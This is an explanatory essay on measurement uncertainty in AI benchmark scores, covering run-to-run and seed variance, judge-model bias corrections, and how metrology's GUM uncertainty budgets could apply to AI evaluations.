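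Agents work through a task in many steps, so their runs have more opportunities to diverge. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one office-software task scored between 0 and 0.679, although every run started from the same state. Such swings partly average out over a whole benchmark. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two agent frameworks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs could therefore be noise.

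Scores can also vary more than a simple model of chance predicts. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek first modelled each success as depending on an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. Results on AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon varied substantially more than this model predicted. Adding a term for the extra variation barely changed the rankings, but showed that standard methods understate the uncertainty. The extra variation might come from faults that affect several attempts, or from tasks that suit one agent better than their general difficulty suggests.

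Rerunning a test on the same set-up cannot reveal an effect that the set-up has on every run. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. The Terminal-Bench team used the post's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, first running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

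### Ten copies of one model

A new training seed can change many answers at once. Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) by training ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for their starting values. Each model trained on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers saved 21 checkpoints, or snapshots, of each model and tested them on 13 benchmarks.

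Their "seed variance" is the standard deviation of the ten models' scores, averaged over the 21 checkpoints. Their table lists it beside the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, and they conclude that seed variance is generally well below the interval. But the half-width is 1.96 standard errors, so the two figures are comparable only after dividing the half-width by 1.96. The table below does this for eight of the benchmarks and for a second version of MMLU. All columns except the first are in points.

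| Benchmark | Items | Seed standard deviation | 95% half-width | Item-sampling standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 2.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.40 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 |
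| MMLU, standard form | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, completion form | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

On COPA, which has only 100 items, the seed figure is about half the standard error. The seed figure is larger than the standard error on five of the 13 benchmarks: the four shown here (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BIG-Bench Hard and standard MMLU) and the mathematics test MATH. It could not be larger if a new seed changed each answer independently. On these five benchmarks, a new seed seems to shift many answers in the same direction, and adding more questions would not average out that shift.

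The models scored 25.86% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the variation between seeds reflects differences in their guesses more than in their knowledge.

### Better model or better recipe?

For a customer choosing between two finished models, the relevant uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and the variation in each model's answers. The customer doesn't need the seed variance, because the models won't be retrained. A developer choosing between two training recipes, such as two mixtures of data, also needs the seed variance, because one recipe may have had a luckier training run.

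For example, the seed standard deviation on ARC-Challenge is 0.80 points. If a developer trains one model per recipe, the difference in score between two equally good recipes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.80 = 1.13$ points. A gap therefore needs to be about 2.2 points before random seed variation becomes an unlikely explanation. Training four models per recipe would halve that threshold.

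*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that seed variance on a fixed test does not include the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A training recipe can reliably beat another on one set of questions but not on a similar set. The paper also used paired tests over questions to compare pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, and on HellaSwag fewer did. Madaan and colleagues' figures show the same contrast, with seed variation above the standard error on Natural Questions and well below it on HellaSwag.

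### Reducing the noise in training comparisons

Madaan and colleagues had the most success when they changed the scoring. A continuous metric uses the model's probability for an answer instead of marking it right or wrong, so small changes in the model no longer flip an item's score from 0 to 1. On HumanEval, this raised the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation across seeds from 6.8 to 124.

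A metric that hardly changes between good and bad models would also score well on that ratio. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing the spread between different models by the noise within one training run. Switching to a continuous metric still helped, raising this new ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP. On 90% of the paper's benchmarks, it also made small models' results more accurate for predicting which of two data recipes would do better at a larger size.

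Madaan and colleagues' second remedy was the completion form of MMLU. The standard form lists the options and asks for a letter, while the completion form measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each option. With the completion form, variation across seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points, and scores rose steadily during training instead of hovering around chance. This helps when testing small models early in training, but Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored 78.7% on the standard form and only 60.6% on the completion form.

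Two methods from human testing helped much less. Item analysis identifies questions that separate strong from weak test-takers, but questions that separated weaker models often didn't separate stronger ones. Removing the least informative questions reduced the standard error modestly and shifted the average score.

Item response theory models ability and question difficulty together, and an earlier group had used it to choose 100 representative questions per benchmark. These subsets estimated average scores fairly well when combined with a statistical correction, but the standard deviation across seeds on HellaSwag rose from 0.21 to more than 2 points. Cutting HellaSwag's 10,042 questions to a random 100 would multiply the standard deviation by about ten if seeds affected each answer independently, so selecting them carefully seems to have gained little precision over a random choice.

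### Evidence from other model sizes

Later studies mostly find that scores averaged over many benchmarks are stable, but scores on individual benchmarks are less so. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was generally very consistent, but a few runs were outliers. A standard deviation calculated from two or three seeds could easily miss them. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the data was fixed. HellaSwag scores were again relatively stable.

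*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds, changing both the starting values and the data order each time. The three baseline models averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across benchmarks. The recipe under test improved on the baseline with the same seed by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so that gain looks reliable. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the recipe's effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either that it hurt or that it helped.

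For larger models, Heineman and colleagues propose using the variation between the last few checkpoints of one training run as a substitute for repeating the training. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting values in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints also tended to vary more between starting values ($R^2 = 0.82$) and between data orders (0.86). They then applied the substitute to models of up to 32 billion parameters. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion models, checkpoint noise on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 15.3% of the average score to 2.4%, but on MMLU it stayed at around 1%. They did not test whether checkpoint noise still tracks the variation between starting values at 32 billion parameters, because they considered repeated training at that size too expensive.

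Repeating a fine-tuning run with a different seed can change a model's score by several points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model on Greek reasoning data, identical except for the seed. They scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. In the lowest-scoring run, the model left out the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the drop was probably due to formatting rather than reasoning.

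## How close do these error bars come to a metrologist's uncertainty budget?

Miller's formulas come from experiment design and the social sciences, and the 2024 paper cites no metrology, so its methods may match the GUM at some steps but not others. The GUM's procedure is to define the measurand, list the influences on the result, correct known biases, quantify each remaining source of uncertainty, combine them and report the total. Most published error bars on benchmark scores include only a single Type A component, which the evaluator calculates from the spread of scores across items or reruns.

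### Defining the measurand

JCGM asks for the measurand to be defined completely enough that it has only one value at the required accuracy. Distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy provides part of that definition by specifying which questions the score is about, but it doesn't specify the prompt, harness or effort setting, which can matter more. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended so heavily on the harness that "Astra's accuracy on ARC-AGI-3" does not have a single value.

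When a quantity depends on a parameter, JCGM treats it as a set of measurands that describe the dependence. An evaluator can do the same by publishing a separate score and error bar for each harness. The evaluator can also define the measurand as average performance across harnesses, but the error bar should then include the variation between harnesses.

### Listing the influences

JCGM lists ten possible sources of uncertainty, and variation between repeated readings is only one of them. Others include unrepresentative samples, environmental conditions and inexact reference standards. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, surveyed ten AI benchmarks and found that none separated out the variation due to prompts or temperature. Some error bars include only the variation between reruns of the same items. According to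 Messing, Vals AI's error bars are of this kind, which would explain the ± 0.00 beside one of its scores.

An evaluator who cannot list every influence can instead let conditions vary and measure the total spread. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, did this with definitions taken from metrology's official vocabulary. Repeatability is the spread of results under unchanged conditions, and reproducibility is the spread when stated conditions change. Belz collected eight scores that five teams had published for one text classifier that grades language learners' essays. The scores ranged from 0.680 to 0.732, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 3.8%.

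For comparison, seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, a coefficient of variation of 2.6%. Much of that spread arose because conservators cleaned dirt and corrosion off the ring in 1991. Four recent weighings on two scales gave a coefficient of variation of 0.5%.

The classifier's scores also look less like random scatter than the 3.8% suggests. Four of them are 0.680 or 0.681, and the other four lie between 0.722 and 0.732. One team got 0.680 on a Mac and 0.722 in a software container (a package that fixes the software environment), with the same code, seed and test data. The software environment therefore had a systematic effect, at least for that team. A metrologist would look for the cause, then specify the environment or correct for its effect. The coefficient of variation measures how far results spread but not how much each influence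 contributes, so it cannot replace an uncertainty budget.

### Correcting known biases

JCGM advises against widening the error bar to cover a known bias instead of correcting for it. The closest match to such a correction in AI evaluation is a method for judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), people and the judge both grade a calibration set. This gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of the answers on the real test, the standard correction for such errors is

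$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, rejects 80% of wrong ones, and accepts 62% of a model's 1,000 answers. Corrected for the judge's errors, the model's accuracy is $0.42/0.70 = 60\%$.

The paper's intervals include the correction's own uncertainty, as the GUM would require. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, the correction raises the standard error from 1.5 points to about 4.1. That is a large increase for removing a 2-point bias, and a larger calibration set would reduce it.

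The method also treats human grades as the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the judge may behave differently on the calibration answers than on the test answers. This would bias the corrected score, and the paper's own diagnostics would not detect it.

Wrong answer keys are another known bias. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-examined the labels in an image benchmark of pictures that models often fail on. Accepting additional correct labels raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. In a second comparison, where the model also lost credit for naming things absent from the picture, its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models less than it changed their scores. On one sample, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.90, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

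The combined effect of several biases in a benchmark may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them raises measured accuracy, while removing duplicates and identification codes that give clues to the label lowers it. Because these effects are not additive, the audit fixed all the defects together and measured accuracy again. The traditional GUM method would also work poorly here, since it assumes a linear or nearly linear model of the measurement, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Data science for the SI* explains.

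### How much do prompts and judges add?

Messing's total evaluation error method comes closest to a full budget. It builds on generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed to separate differences between test-takers from differences between questions and graders. The first test used 141 model responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three judge models graded every response under several wordings of the grading prompt. The variance of the average score broke down as follows:

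| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording by itself | under 0.5% |

The three rows that involve judges add up to 73%. Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges vary, but the total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge.

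On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance and differences between prompts only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Including that prompt and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share of the variance to 70%. The prompt component therefore depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator counts as equivalent, and that choice is part of defining the measurand.

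A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why more items cannot remove all of this variance. With $N$ items, $V$ prompts and $M$ judges,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt×judge}}}{VM}$$

Only the terms with $N$ in the denominator shrink as the benchmark grows. A lenient judge inflates scores on every item, so averaging over more items doesn't remove the bias.

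An error bar that ignores differences between judges can become less reliable as data accumulate. Messing had judges score matches from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' responses. The target was the average verdict across three judges and five prompts. Nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. The extra matches narrowed each interval but left it centered on one judge's verdicts.

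Harnesses have a similar effect on agent benchmarks. Messing re-analysed 17 models that had attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six harnesses. The published intervals, which include only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When Messing added variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals separated none. The wider intervals suit claims about models in general, but a customer who will always use one harness doesn't need the harness component.

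### When the judge's leniency cancels

If one judge grades two models equally leniently, its leniency disappears from the difference between their scores. What remains is any tendency to favour one of the models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this tendency with 350,000 judgments of AI systems by nine judges. The study reports reliability, the share of variance in the systems' scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability cannot exceed

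$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system×judge}}}$$

For six current judge models, this ceiling was 0.798 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, just below the conventional threshold of 0.8. With 30 items, it took five judges to reach 0.8. On the three other sets of items, the ceiling was between 0.83 and 0.93, so one good judge can be enough to reach the threshold. Adding the other three judges, including a deliberately weak model and an older one, lowered all four ceilings to between 0.60 and 0.79.

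The grading method matters at least as much as the number of judges. When judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though this estimate comes from only 11 systems. Choosing between responses also introduced another bias: a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind. Evaluators can largely remove this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

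### A worked budget

Suppose a judge model graded the 1,000 answers behind model A's score of 72.0% in the earlier example, which had a standard error of 1.4 points. Suppose also that the standard uncertainty is 0.6 points from the prompt and 1.0 from the judge. The evaluator could get these two figures by trying several prompts and judges, which would be a Type A evaluation, or from earlier studies, which would be Type B. If the three components are independent, the total is

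$$u_c = \sqrt{1.4^2 + 0.6^2 + 1.0^2} = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

The table shows what more items and more judges would buy, in points.

| Design | Items and answers | Prompt | Judge | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one judge | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 items, one judge | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 items, three judges | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 items, three judges | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

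Using four times as many items would halve the usual error bar but reduce the full uncertainty by only about a quarter. Even with unlimited items, an uncertainty of 1.2 points would remain. The rows with three judges assume that the judges err independently. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so three models from one company would probably reduce the uncertainty less than three independent judges would.

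Correlations between components can change the total considerably. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors in series, each calibrated against the same standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Any error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction, so the total uncertainty is 1 ohm, not the 0.32 ohms that the formula for independent components gives.

Good AI practice comes closest to the GUM in how it handles correlation. When one score is subtracted from another, the errors they share cancel. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests, among other things, whether models can predict how a program's running time grows with its input. A wrong label in that benchmark is wrong for every model, so treating label errors as independent across models overstated the standard deviation of the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. Miller's paired comparison applies the same principle to item difficulty,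 and his clustered standard error accounts for correlated items within one score.

### Reporting the total

A metrologist could report the first row of the table as 72.0% ± 3.6 points, with a coverage factor of 2 and a level of confidence of about 95%. JCGM reserves the term "confidence interval" for cases where every component is Type A. It also advises against writing ± before a single standard uncertainty, because readers tend to mistake the range for a wider interval. Readers could misread the unlabelled figures on AI leaderboards in the same way. The metrologist's report should list every component and correction in enough detail for someone else to update the result later.

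Papers that use judge models usually disclose much less. In Anand's audit, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on who classified the papers.

### Contamination and missing standards

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. It usually raises the score. Rerunning the test does not reveal it, but a model's agreement with wrong labels in the answer key sometimes does. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong labels that newer benchmarks had copied unchanged from older ones. One reward model (a model that scores answers during another model's training) agreed with the suspected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have learned the key, or its developers may have tuned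 it too closely to the benchmark.

Under the GUM, an evaluator can include such an effect if they can put limits on it. Suppose contamination added between 0 and 3 points to a score, with every value in that range equally likely. The evaluator would subtract 1.5 points from the score and add a Type B component of $1.5/\sqrt{3} = 0.87$ points to the budget. They would need evidence for the upper limit of 3, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data to provide that evidence.

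Benchmarks also lack traceability, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines as an unbroken chain of calibrations to recognised standards, with an uncertainty at each stage. The certificate of the standard block in the earlier length measurement was one link in such a chain. A benchmark's nearest equivalent is its answer key, which usually has no stated uncertainty.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended traceable calibration. It found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. The AI Standards Hub suggests that national metrology institutes could develop quality-assured benchmark datasets. These would make answer keys more trustworthy, but they could not show that the questions test the right ability.

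### Is a capability a measurand?

*Machine Learning Based Measurement Models* points out that the GUM assumes any uncertainty from the measurand's definition is negligible compared with the other components. That assumption fails for "reasoning ability". Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI capabilities are often ill-defined, that researchers can observe them only indirectly, and that they change with context. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an international conference, add that tests often fail to capture abstract concepts such as deception. An uncertainty budget cannot fix these problems. Messing notes that a toxicity test without coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete results.

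Metrologists measure some quantities that they define largely by a procedure. Hardness, one of JCGM's worked examples, depends on how deep a standard tip sinks into a material under a set load. Similarly, accuracy on a named benchmark with a fixed prompt, harness and grader can be a reasonably well-defined measurand. Inferring a general capability from that accuracy requires separate evidence, such as results on different tests or in real use.

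Another objection comes from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) observe that the GUM does not cover the output of a classifier. A label such as "forest" or "water" is a category with no natural order, so it has no standard deviation. The objection applies to a model's individual answers more than to its benchmark score, because the share of right answers is an ordinary number. They propose extending the GUM by giving each possible category a probability. It could also be useful for answer keys to give the probability that each label is correct, so that evaluators could carry that doubt through to the score.

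In a research topic, EURAMET, the European association of metrology institutes, calls for guidelines on uncertainties specific to AI, as a step towards a future extension of the GUM, and for benchmark procedures that use standardised real-world data. Its examples include radiotherapy and autonomous driving, where the measurand is usually easier to define than a chatbot's general ability.
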